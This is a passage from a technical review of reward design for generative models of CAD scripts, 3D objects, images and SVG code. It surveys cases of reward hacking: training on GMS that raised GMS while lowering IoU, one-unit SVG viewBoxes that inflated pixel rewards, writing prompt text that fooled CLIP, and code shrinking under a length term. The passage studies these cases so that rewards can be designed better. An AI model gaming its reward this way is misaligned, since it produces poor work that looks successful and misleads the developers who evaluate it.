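A plain bounding box can score higher on average than a careful script, even when the box's IoU is mediocre. Suppose a part fills half of its bounding box, and a careful script for the part runs 60% of the time, with an IoU of 0.7 when it does. The careful script averages 0.42, and the box, which always runs, averages 0.5. Adding ConCAD's 0.1 for execution widens the gap, to 0.48 against 0.60. But if the careful script matches 80% of the code patterns, it gets another 0.24 whether it runs or not. Its average rises to 0.72, which is higher than the box's unless the box also matches many patterns. If all three terms counted only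 when the code ran, the careful script would average about 0.62, barely above the box's 0.60. In this case, rewarding pattern matches even in code that fails gives more protection against the box.

Small features are especially easy to miss. Chen and colleagues show that the IoU penalty for a missing hole shrinks with the cube of the hole's size, so the penalty for a hole half as wide and half as deep is an eighth as large. They confirmed this by removing holes of six sizes from a test part. Switching to Chamfer distance doesn't solve the problem, because its penalty shrinks just as fast. A smaller hole has less surface, and that surface is closer to the rest of the part. Random sampling can also miss small features. ConCAD estimates IoU from 8,192 points, so a feature with 0.01% of the sampled volume contains less than one point on average. Guan and colleagues suspect that sparse sampling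 of thin walls and cavities may have led to reward hacking in some of their failure cases, but they didn't measure this.

IoU can stay high even when a part's small features are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that, of 1,007 generated parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 had a DrawScore below 0.95. In *ABRA-CAD*, Bharathi and Muthuganapathy (2026) removed a 0.2 mm bevel from a part. IoU stayed at 0.99994, while a measure that gives every patch of surface equal weight dropped to 0.704. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model approximates the number of teeth on a gear, because a gear with one tooth too few looks almost the same as the correct one. Some evaluations therefore add explicit checks. *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) counts the holes of each radius, and *CADBench* (2026) recommends using surface measures alongside volume.

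Even so, in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the IoU reward gave the best results on three of the four measures in the table. Their model started with an average IoU of 0.34, so it was getting whole shapes wrong, and IoU is sensitive to such errors. Missing holes should matter more once a model's average IoU is close to 1. The reward based on sharp edges ignored smooth outlines and hidden lines, and training on it lowered DrawScore.

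### How alignment makes the score more lenient

Scorers often align the two solids before comparing them. ConCAD centres each solid and divides its size by the root-mean-square distance of its material from the centre. It then measures IoU in five orientations and keeps the highest value. The five are the original orientation, one that lines up the solids' main axes, and three that each add a half-turn around one of those axes.

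A bracket built upside down and ten times too large can therefore get a full score. Ignoring size and orientation is reasonable when the input is a single picture, which doesn't reveal the true size, and when different scripts can build the same part in different orientations. It is less reasonable if the part has to fit into an assembly.

Taking the highest value also raises the reward for wrong shapes more than for right ones. Suppose a wrong part has overlaps of 0.50, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.47 in the five orientations. Its reward is 0.61 instead of 0.50, while a perfect part already scores 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.39. Rescaling also changes the bounding-box calculation, because the box no longer encloses the part exactly and its score can differ from the fraction filled.

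Kabisov and colleagues measured part of this leniency by evaluating an earlier generator, cadrille, on DeepCAD, a collection of mostly simple parts. Its average IoU was 92.9% when the scorer recentred and rescaled each output, but 89.7% when the output had to be in the right place at the right size. On MCB, a collection of real mechanical components, the difference was smaller (67.0% against 66.2%).

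A strict scorer makes training harder. Chen and colleagues rescaled the shapes because their model often got the size wrong, and whole groups of outputs would otherwise have scored zero. Niu and colleagues, by contrast, were strict about orientation and told the GPT-4o judge to deduct heavily for a wrong frame of reference.

### Changing only the reward in CADENA

CADENA reconstructs a mesh as a program, one operation at a time. After each operation, the geometry engine builds the partial solid, and the model receives it overlaid on the target before generating the next operation. During training, the model samples 32 candidates for an operation, and each is rewarded with the IoU of the resulting solid with the target, or zero if the code fails.

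Kabisov and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives. One adds a KL penalty to the IoU reward. The other, called MPR, samples points on both surfaces. Precision $P$ is the share of the output's points that lie close to the target, and recall $R$ is the share of the target's points that lie close to the output:

$$\text{MPR} = 0.6\,M(0.5) + 0.4\,M(1.0), \qquad M(\tau) = w_P P(\tau) + w_R R(\tau)$$

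The distance limit $\tau$ is 0.5 or 1 unit on a part whose longest side is 200 units. One version weighs precision and recall equally, and another gives precision 90% of the weight. The table shows average IoU, with the share of invalid programs in brackets. Fusion 360 is a collection of designs made by people.

| Test set | Before reward training | IoU | IoU with KL penalty | MPR, equal weights | MPR, 90% precision |
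|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD, 1,000 parts | 0.919 (4.2%) | 0.962 (0.8%) | 0.965 (0.3%) | 0.947 (0.2%) | 0.955 (0.2%) |
| Fusion 360, 1,000 parts | 0.880 (5.7%) | 0.932 (3.1%) | 0.938 (1.0%) | 0.911 (0.6%) | 0.930 (0.3%) |
| MCB, 1,000 parts | 0.847 (11.7%) | 0.914 (0.9%) | 0.934 (0.0%) | 0.900 (0.7%) | 0.924 (0.1%) |
| DeepCAD, full | 0.917 (2.6%) | 0.961 (0.4%) | 0.959 (0.5%) | – | – |
| Fusion 360, full | 0.888 (3.8%) | 0.941 (1.2%) | 0.943 (0.9%) | – | – |
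| MCB, full | 0.752 (12.0%) | 0.883 (0.7%) | 0.882 (1.0%) | – | – |

On the smaller samples, the KL penalty improved IoU and reduced invalid programs on every dataset. This advantage disappeared on the full test sets, and Kabisov and colleagues left the penalty out of their final model. The penalty's IoU lead of 0.02 on the MCB sample vanished in the full test, so the precision-weighted reward's lead of 0.01 over plain IoU on that sample is weak evidence that it works better. Kabisov and colleagues did not run MPR on the full sets.

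The precision-weighted formula can also reward an incomplete shape more than a complete one, though the paper reports no model that exploited this. Suppose a model accurately builds only one leg of a bracket, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.4 at both distance limits. Its reward is 0.895, while a complete but slightly inaccurate bracket with 0.85 on both measures gets 0.85. With equal weights, the leg would score only 0.675.

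The IoU averages exclude invalid outputs, which makes unreliable models look better. On the full MCB set, average IoU improved from 0.75 to 0.88, but if invalid outputs counted as zero, the improvement would be from about 0.66 to 0.88. In a more extreme case from *ConCAD*, an untrained model whose programs failed 98% of the time still scored 0.850 for design relations, because that measure covered only the solids it built.

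Kabisov and colleagues also tried their own evaluation measure, GMS, as a reward. GMS matches surface points by direction as well as position, so that a cylinder doesn't match a many-sided prism with the same volume. Training on GMS raised it but lowered IoU on all three samples. On MCB, GMS rose from 68.6 to 72.9 out of 100, while IoU fell from 0.803 to 0.759 and the median Chamfer distance doubled. Training the same starting model on IoU instead improved all three measures. This is an observed case of reward hacking, even though GMS was carefully designed.

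The tolerance in GMS may explain it. The measure rescales both parts to fit a cube with sides of 1 and accepts a match up to 0.05 away. A wall could shift by 0.04 without lowering the score if it still faced the right way. Chen and colleagues' F-score also checks position and direction, but it allows an error of only 0.5% of the part's diagonal. Training on it raised IoU from 0.338 to 0.439. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison only suggests that tolerance was the cause.

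### When the model can stop or revise

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterCAD*, let a model correct its own program. It reads an engineering drawing, writes a draft and then decides whether to revise or stop, for up to four turns. The reward is

$$R = R_{final} + 0.10\,R_{format} + 0.05\,R_{syntax} + 0.20\,R_{decision}$$

$R_{final}$ measures the geometry of the final program. If the last message contains only a notice that the model has stopped, the scorer uses the most recent valid code. Otherwise, a model that stopped without repeating its program would get no geometric reward.

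Scoring the final program, rather than the improvement between drafts, keeps the model from earning extra reward by writing a bad draft on purpose and then repairing it. If the last revision doesn't run, the scorer falls back to the earlier code, so the model loses little. But a revision that runs replaces the draft even if it is worse. Suppose a draft scores 0.90 and a revision is equally likely to score 0.94 or 0.80. The average after revising is 0.87, so stopping gives a higher expected score on the final-program term.

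The decision term rewards stopping only when the program is good enough, which discourages the model from stopping too early. Its weight of 0.2 is large compared with the 0.03 at stake in this example. If the standard for "good enough" were above 0.90, the term could push the model to revise even when revision makes the program worse on average. This risk follows from the weights, but the paper reports no such behaviour.

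*RA-CAD* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2026) also scores only the final program in a multi-turn process, and it applies that score to the model's written critiques as well as its code. One of the reward's two terms compares the program's lines, arcs and circles with those in the reference. As in ConCAD, a script that doesn't run can still earn this part of the reward.

The average IoU of Wu and colleagues' better model rose from 89.9% after the first turn to 91.6% after the fourth. The model stopped by the second turn on 90.8% of drawings. They interpret this as the model adapting the number of turns to the difficulty of the part, but a model that stopped too early could show the same pattern. Forcing one more revision after each stop and checking whether IoU rises would help distinguish these explanations. Most of the improvement came from training rather than the extra turns, since the same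 model's IoU was only 57.4% after the first supervised stage.

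## Text-to-3D and text-to-image models: adding up several learned judges

A CAD reward can calculate how much a generated shape overlaps a target solid, but a prompt such as "a brown fox wearing a hat" has no single target because many different foxes would satisfy it. Developers of text-to-3D and text-to-image models therefore rely on learned judges, neural networks that predict how people would rate a picture or answer questions about it. People still design the composite reward by hand, choosing the judges, deciding what each one scores and writing the formula that combines them.

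### Scoring an object from its pictures

Most judges accept only pictures, so the scorer renders the object from several directions and turns the resulting scores into one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nabla-R2D3*, take an average:

$$\log R_{3D}(z) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\log R(g(z,c))\right]$$

Here $g(z,c)$ is the picture of object $z$ from camera position $c$, and $R$ is the judge's score. Training uses four views at a time, roughly from the front, back and sides.

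Other systems take the highest score among the views. Suppose one object scores 5 from the front and 2 from five other directions, while another scores 4 from all six. The first object has the higher maximum (5 against 4) but the lower average (2.5 against 4). Taking the maximum can therefore reward a model for making one good side and neglecting the rest.

An average score across views can miss contradictions between them. For example, an animal with one face on the front and another on the back may look fine in each picture. *Nabla-R2D3* shows a severe case from a model trained on averaged scores with DRaFT, a competing method. The paper's own method avoided the problem in the same comparison, so averaging was not the only cause.

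A judge can also mistake colour for shape. One reward in *Nabla-R2D3* compares the object's normal map, which records the direction that each point of its surface faces, with one that a neural network estimates from the colour picture. The reward is higher when the two agree. For a juice carton with grapes on it, the network estimated the wrong surface, possibly because it took printed grapes for raised ones, and training steered the generator towards that wrong geometry. Liu and colleagues call this an imperfect reward and list reward hacking separately, but it is also hacking by the definition used here, because the wrong shape gets a higher reward.

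They reserve the term for long training runs, in which objects gradually lost their natural shape and meaning. Animals' feet became unnatural in runs that used either of two judges alone: Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive a picture is, and HPSv2, which predicts human preference given the prompt. Training on Aesthetic Score raised that score from 4.72 to 6.44, but a measure of similarity between picture and prompt fell from 0.346 to 0.259. With HPSv2, the similarity rose slightly, to 0.354. Including the prompt in the score seems to have kept the pictures matched to their prompts without preventing the unnatural feet.

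*Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization* reports a similar confusion between colour and shape. Its only judge is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which receives six views and a reference image and gives a single score from 1 to 5 for fidelity, plausibility and orientation. Under three common training methods, the defects included a hand with four fingers, a broken staircase and a forehead that took the shape of a flame because of the colours in the reference image. The paper's own method did better with the same judge, so such defects depend on the training method as well as the reward.

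### Different judges for coarse and fine shape

*Are We Ready for RL in Text-to-3D Generation?* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the scoring among several judges. Its model, AR3D-R1, first writes a plan for the object's overall shape and generates a coarse mesh, then describes the details and generates a refined mesh with textures. The training algorithm, Hi-GRPO, is a version of GRPO that gives each step its own reward.

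| Judge | Coarse step | Fine step | Use of the six views |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | Human preference (0–1) | Human preference (0–1) | Highest score |
| UnifiedReward | Match between shape and prompt (1–5) | Prompt match, logic and style (1–5 each) | Highest score |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Right category (0 or 1) | Colour, material and texture (0–1 each) | All six together |
| ShapeLLM | – | Presence and completeness of parts (0–2) | None; uses points sampled from the mesh |

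With the judges' scores written as $H$, $U$, $Q$ and $P$ in the order of the table, the rewards are

$$R_{fine} = H_2 + \frac{U_2}{3} + \frac{Q_2}{3} + \frac{P_2}{2}, \qquad R_{coarse} = H_1 + U_1 + Q_1 + R_{fine}$$

The coarse step also receives the fine step's reward, so a promising coarse shape earns less if it leads to a poor final object.

The divisors are meant to give the judges equal influence, but they only correct for the number of questions. $U_2/3$ still runs from 1 to 5, while the other three terms run from 0 to 1. In the coarse step, one extra point from UnifiedReward makes up for an object of the wrong category. HPS probably has the least influence, since its scores vary little. In *Nabla-R2D3*, the training method that raised HPSv2 most only increased its average from 0.23 to 0.33. These imbalances follow from the formula, and Tang and colleagues don't report a model that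 exploited them.

Their ablation adds judges in stages. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match the prompt. The kernel distance measures how far generated objects are from real examples, so lower is better.

| Coarse-step judges | Fine-step judges | CLIP score | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | HPS, UnifiedReward | 25.0 | 0.235 |
| None | HPS, UnifiedReward, Qwen | 25.7 | 0.223 |
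| HPS, UnifiedReward | HPS, UnifiedReward, Qwen | 27.8 | 0.194 |
| HPS, UnifiedReward, Qwen | HPS, UnifiedReward, Qwen | 28.3 | 0.182 |
| HPS, UnifiedReward | All four | 28.6 | 0.178 |
| HPS, UnifiedReward, Qwen | All four | 29.3 | 0.156 |

Removing ShapeLLM from the full set lowers the CLIP score by 1.0, and removing the coarse category check lowers it by 0.7. ShapeLLM uses 3D points because images often don't show clearly which parts an object has, so it adds information that the image-based judges lack. No run removes HPS or UnifiedReward from the fine step, so the table doesn't show whether either does harm there.

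In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues used only the coarse-step judges. The CLIP score fell from 25.2 to 24.8 and textures became visibly worse, as expected from a reward that covers shape but ignores surface detail. With both sets of judges, the score reached 28.7.

### One quality at a time

*OuroReward* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training judge, either HyperScore or Rank2Score, that gives an object four scores: alignment with the prompt, geometry, texture and overall quality. The usual approach averages these scores, which lets the easiest one dominate. OuroReward instead moves through them in sequence.

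To choose the order, the method runs four short training runs, each of five steps on one score. It measures whether the updates for two scores point in similar directions and whether the scores rise and fall together. It then picks the circular order in which neighbours are most compatible and starts with the score that is most compatible with the rest. The result was overall quality, alignment, geometry, texture. At any time the reward is

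$$R = H_k R_k + (1-H_k)R_{k+1}$$

where $R_k$ is the current score, $R_{k+1}$ is the next and $H_k$ is the headroom, roughly the share of the current score's range still to be gained. If outputs already reach 70% of that range, the current score has a weight of 0.3 and the next has 0.7. Once the headroom stops changing much, training advances. After texture, it returns to overall quality until the end.

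The four scores conflicted less than descriptions of them suggest. With averaging, the similarity between updates after 150 steps on the generator TRELLIS ranged from 0.39 (geometry and texture) to 0.75 (alignment and overall quality), on a scale from −1 to 1. Changes in the scores had an average correlation of 0.82. OuroReward raised the lowest similarity to 0.54 and the average correlation to 0.87. But all four scores come from retrained copies of the same judge, so their agreement is weak evidence that the object has improved.

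The benefit also depends on the order. Averaging gave a Rank2Score of 4.374 and the chosen order gave 4.525, but the reverse order gave 4.361. The reverse order also did worse than averaging on the other three judges in that comparison.

### Higher scores from the training judge only

Cui and colleagues also scored their models with unseen judges, which were not used in training. The table shows the runs that used HyperScore as the training judge. DiffusionNFT is an alternative to GRPO, and the full method combines OuroReward with a rule for selecting prompts of suitable difficulty.

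| Generator and training | HyperScore | Rank2Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Uni3D | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS, before | 3.466 | 3.713 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 6.483 |
| GRPO | 3.782 | 3.696 | 0.205 | 0.364 | 0.252 | 6.479 |
| DiffusionNFT | 4.050 | 3.798 | 0.213 | 0.467 | 0.261 | 6.671 |
| GRPO, full method | 4.278 | 3.861 | 0.219 | 0.598 | 0.260 | 6.710 |
| DiffusionNFT, full method | 4.483 | 3.937 | 0.228 | 0.662 | 0.266 | 6.835 |
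| Hunyuan3D-2.1, before | 3.625 | 4.151 | 0.232 | 0.519 | 0.265 | 6.897 |
| GRPO | 3.912 | 4.120 | 0.218 | 0.498 | 0.259 | 6.590 |
| DiffusionNFT | 4.183 | 4.156 | 0.234 | 0.554 | 0.267 | 6.863 |
| GRPO, full method | 4.316 | 4.221 | 0.240 | 0.726 | 0.273 | 7.135 |
| DiffusionNFT, full method | 4.617 | 4.276 | 0.243 | 0.745 | 0.277 | 7.337 |

GRPO on Hunyuan3D is the clearest case of hacking. HyperScore rose by 8%, while the scores from all five unseen judges fell. On TRELLIS, GRPO raised HyperScore by 9% but barely changed the unseen judges' scores. Four fell and one rose, by amounts so small that chance could explain them.

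Averaging four scores doesn't always have this result. Training on the same average with DiffusionNFT improved every unseen score on TRELLIS and four of five on Hunyuan3D. The full method had the highest HyperScore and the highest unseen scores, so a large gain on the training judge isn't by itself a sign of hacking.

People agreed with the judges about which training method was best. Participants ranked the results for 300 prompts. In the TRELLIS runs, the full method won 62% of the time with DiffusionNFT and 34% with GRPO, while plain DiffusionNFT won 3% and plain GRPO won 1%. These shares add up to 100%, so the study compared only trained models and can't confirm that plain GRPO made objects worse than no reward training.

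The choice of judge used for training affected how much the other judges' scores improved. When Cui and colleagues trained TRELLIS on Uni3D, which compares 3D points with the prompt, the Uni3D score more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540, but Rank2Score rose only from 3.713 to 3.732 and Qwen3-VL's score from 6.483 to 6.501. Training on Rank2Score instead raised Qwen3-VL's score to 6.982.

### Artifacts that the image judges miss

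Image generators make it easier to see which judge causes which fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for about 3,000 steps.

With HPS as the reward, pictures had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and objects matched the prompt less well. The metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested items, led to plain scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism. ORM, a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, had the same effect. Adding HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier scores, but the pictures remained saturated and unrealistic.

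All four rewards also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with artifacts and one without, and checked which image in each pair each judge scored higher. When computing accuracy, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Judge | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
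|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance, and Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated and HPS were used only to break the detector's ties, the combination would be right about 61% of the time. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA more often gave the damaged image the higher score, so adding either to a reward could make artifacts more common.

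Hong and colleagues built the ArtifactReward term to fill this gap. Its score is the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the question, without retraining the model. In each round, the procedure collected images that were misclassified with the current question, generated new wordings from an analysis of those errors and kept the wordings that worked best. The final question mentions odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

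The 80% accuracy would be inflated if the test pairs overlapped with the images used to improve the question, so training runs are a better test. The next table shows results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o. T2I-R1 is an existing system whose reward combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image.

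| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 + ArtifactReward | 0.495 | 0.645 | 0.600 |

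HPS alone made pictures more attractive but less realistic than before training. ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism but reduced the gain in aesthetics, partly because colours became less exaggerated. Every reward, including HPS, improved realism in the smaller version of Janus-Pro, which scored only 0.355 before training, so the same judge can help a weak generator and damage a stronger one.

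### Whether judges cover each other's errors

The WISE results partly support the hope that combining judges offsets their individual flaws. HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered the larger model's realism when used alone, but together they raised it above the starting point. T2I-R1's four judges raised it slightly more.

Still, HPS with ArtifactReward produced more realistic pictures than T2I-R1's four judges. On EvalAlign, another benchmark, the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports a faithfulness score of 0.764 for the untrained smaller model and 0.769 after training with T2I-R1's reward. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.902. On a third benchmark, however, ArtifactReward slightly lowered the perceptual quality of images from the larger model trained with HPS and Grounding DINO. All three benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may have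 weaknesses of their own.

Adding judges may help little when each one is barely better than chance. If three judges each pick the sound image 68% of the time and make unrelated errors, a majority vote is right 76% of the time. If each is right 53% of the time, as HPS was, the vote is right only 54% of the time.

The judges' errors are probably related, too. HPS and Aesthetic Score are both based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and both led to unnatural feet in *Nabla-R2D3*. Tang and colleagues trained AR3D-R1 with HPS as one of the judges and evaluated it with a CLIP score, so that score isn't a fully independent check, but the kernel distance they measured improved along with it.

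The strongest evidence for combining judges comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They trained the generator FLUX.2-dev and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare its pictures with the original model's. Training on predicted human preference alone gave a win rate of 51%, training on a checklist of requested content alone gave 37%, and training on both gave 59%. Adding a judge that penalised unwanted additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence, raised the rate to 64%. In blind votes by users, this last model's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190.

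Training on both preference and the checklist also created a new problem. When a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model added a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such extra objects make the requested content easier for the judge to recognise.

Even with all three judges, an audit of 205 failures found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled text and turned requested illustrations into photorealistic images. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each. Adding the detectors' scores to the reward lowered the win rate to 53%. When a detection instead cancelled any positive preference score, the win rate was 63%, about the same as without detectors, but more of the wins came from clean text. The same Qwen model answers the checklist, penalises unwanted additions and runs the detectors, so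 an artifact it fails to recognise could pass all three checks.

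## SVG code: exploiting the renderer and the text judge

A model that draws vector graphics writes code, as CAD generators do, but its reward comes from the picture that the code produces. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. This file draws a red circle:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>
</svg>
```

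The viewBox declares the drawing area, here a square with sides of 100 units. The next line puts a circle with a radius of 40 at the centre of the square. Other commands draw rectangles, curved paths and text. A program called a renderer turns the file into pixels. Designers can enlarge the drawing without blurring it and change a shape by editing a number.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to write SVG code from a picture or a text prompt. For the picture task, the models first learned to imitate 1.7 million existing files, but they still misplaced shapes in difficult pictures or repeated commands until they reached the length limit. In the second stage, the model wrote 64 files for each picture, a renderer drew them, and group-relative training compared their rewards. The researchers left out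 the KL penalty because the reward rose faster without it in a 150-step test. They don't report whether the penalty would have limited any of the exploits described below.

### The terms of the reward

The reward is a weighted sum. Its pixel term compares the target picture with the rendered drawing:

$$R_{img} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\left\|I_{in}^{norm} - I_{pred}^{norm}\right\|^2,\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

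Here $N$ is the number of pixel values, and "norm" means that the code shifts and scales each picture's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared difference then equals $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two pictures, so the term equals $2\rho-1$ for any correlation above zero. A perfect copy scores 1, a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.8, and an unrelated picture scores −1. The scaling keeps overall brightness from dominating the score, but it also means that a washed-out copy with half the contrast would score 1. A second version makes the same comparison after an edge detector has reduced both pictures to blurred outlines.

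The perceptual term uses DreamSim, which combines three image networks to estimate how similar two pictures look. The paper gives the term as $R_{sim} = 1 - 2 \times sim$ and calls $sim$ a similarity, but if it were one, identical pictures would get the lowest score. The formula would work if $sim$ were a distance that is 0 for identical pictures. The term also has a version for edges.

The last term rewards short code:

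$$R_{len} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ L_{pred} - L_{gt}/2)}{L_{gt}}\right)^2$$

$L_{pred}$ is the length of the model's SVG code in tokens and $L_{gt}$ is the length of the reference file. The scoring code clips the result to between −1 and 1. An SVG half as long as the reference or shorter scores 1, one of equal length scores 0.75, and one 1.5 times as long scores 0.

Text prompts have no target picture, so their reward used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and a yes-or-no judgment from a vision-language model on whether the drawing resembled the description. The paper doesn't list the weights of these terms, apart from an early weight of 0.1 for length.

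### A drawing area of one unit

In the first exploit, the model declared a tiny drawing area, such as a viewBox one unit wide and high. The scoring code used the viewBox to choose the resolution of the rendered picture, then shrank the target to the same size. This removed most of the detail from both pictures, which made the image-based reward artificially high.

Shrinking a picture from 200 × 200 pixels to 2 × 2 averages 10,000 pixels into each new pixel. A detailed face in one corner becomes a slightly darker patch, and so does a smudge of the same average shade. The pixel formula suggests a more extreme case, in which each picture is shrunk to a single grey pixel. Subtracting the mean turns that pixel into 0, so if the code also avoids dividing by zero, any two such pictures match perfectly, whatever they originally showed.

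Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the target's size and proportions. The renderer now enlarges a one-unit drawing area to full size, so declaring a small one no longer hides anything. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pixel term, but the model writes the drawing commands and the code adds the opening SVG line, so the model has no drawing area to declare.

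### Code that kept getting shorter

In some runs, the model's code became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the length term. A perfect copy with the reference's length scores 0.75 on this term, while code half as long scores 1. If the length and pixel terms had equal weights, halving the code's length would add 0.25 to the reward, enough to offset a drop in the correlation from 1 to 0.875.

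This explains why the model would shorten its code to half the reference length, but not why it went further. The paper's explanation is that even shorter code earns still higher rewards, but in the printed formula the length term stays at 1 below half the reference length. A flat term can still let the length drift. Suppose four drawings have 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the reference length. Their length scores are 1, 1, 0.96 and 0.84. The first two are equally far above the mean of 0.95, so the term reinforces them equally, and only the image terms oppose the shorter one. The researchers also limited output length to slightly above the longest reference in each batch, and they note that this encouraged shorter code.

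They first tried a fixed score of −1 for any drawing below half the reference length. Under the printed formula, a drawing at 50% earns 1, the best score, and one at 49% earns −1, the worst. A model can't control its length that precisely, which may be why this fix worked less well than their preferred one, lowering the weight of the length term to 0.1 early in training and then raising it gradually.

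The schedule makes sense because, before reward training, the smaller of the two main models wrote about 2,500 tokens more than the reference on average. Length scores within a group could therefore range from −1 to 1 and dominate the updates before the model had learned to draw well. However, the schedule doesn't change the formula, so a perfect copy at full length still earns less than an equally good drawing at half the length.

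After training, the same model's code was on average 199 tokens shorter than the references. Another model's code was roughly 1,500 tokens shorter, so the references must average at least about that length. The trained model's code therefore averaged at least about 86% of the reference length, well above the point where the term becomes flat.

Kaduri and colleagues later tested the formula on a different model, with fixed length weights from 0.3 to 20 and a weight of 1 for the pixel term. A moderate length weight shortened the code and improved several measures of picture quality, probably because the original model often repeated commands that added nothing to the picture. Stronger weights shortened the code further but made the pictures significantly worse. In their setup, a blank drawing gets −1 for the picture and would get the maximum of 1 for length. With a length weight $w$, its total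 is $w-1$, while a perfect copy at full length gets $1+0.75w$, so the blank drawing scores higher when $w$ is above 8. Kaduri and colleagues don't report that the model produced blank drawings.

Other SVG systems have to discourage either too many elements or too few. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its model tends to pile up redundant elements during reinforcement learning, so it adds a reward term for efficient code. *GVR-Coder* (2026) warns that a reward for tidy diagrams can favor overly simple ones, since they have fewer places for layout errors. It therefore rewards diagrams whose number of elements is close to the reference. *SVGen* (2025) encourages at least as many paths as the reference icon has.

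The project page by Rodriguez and colleagues shows a simplified length term, $-|L_{pred}-L_{gt}|$, that penalizes code for being longer or shorter than the ground truth. This term would have discouraged the collapse, but the paper uses a different formula.

### Writing the prompt instead of drawing it

In the text task, the model learned to write the prompt into the picture with SVG's text command. For a prompt such as "a purple clipboard", it could display those words instead of drawing a clipboard. CLIP gave such pictures high scores because it matched the visible words to the prompt.

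Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements before rendering, so the words no longer reached the judges. They also added the vision-language judge to reduce the reward's reliance on CLIP. CLIP was trained mainly on natural images, and it also gave little useful guidance on drawings made of simple shapes.

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule against the same exploit, giving zero reward to any drawing with text elements. They also removed text-heavy drawings from their training data so the model would rarely get a request for lettering it wasn't allowed to write.

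Suppose a model draws a good dog and writes "dog" underneath. Under the rule that deletes text, the model still gets credit for the dog but has no reason to stop writing the word. The zero-reward rule discourages the word, but it gives this drawing the same score as a caption with no dog. Neither rule prevents a model from drawing letters with lines and curves, though that would take more skill than using the text command, and neither paper reports it.

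These exploits also differ in how completely a repair can close them. The tiny drawing area worked because the output controlled the resolution at which it was tested, and rendering at a fixed resolution removed that control. The code shrank because the length term rewarded shortness without penalizing code that was too short. The token count was correct, so the repair had to change the incentive. The written prompts exploited an error in CLIP, which counts a word as evidence of the object it names. Deleting text elements removes the easiest way to trigger that error but doesn't correct it, and the second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

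### Which terms mattered and how well the repairs worked

Rodriguez and colleagues compared combinations of reward terms on the smaller model. The next table gives the best scores each run reached on 500 difficult pictures. Lower is better for pixel error and LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference. Higher is better for SSIM, which compares local structure, and DINO, which compares features from an image network.

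| Reward | Pixel error | LPIPS | SSIM | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 7.48 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 92.60 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| Pixels on edges | 4.60 | 10.95 | 88.30 | 95.60 |
| Both pixel terms | 4.50 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 96.00 |
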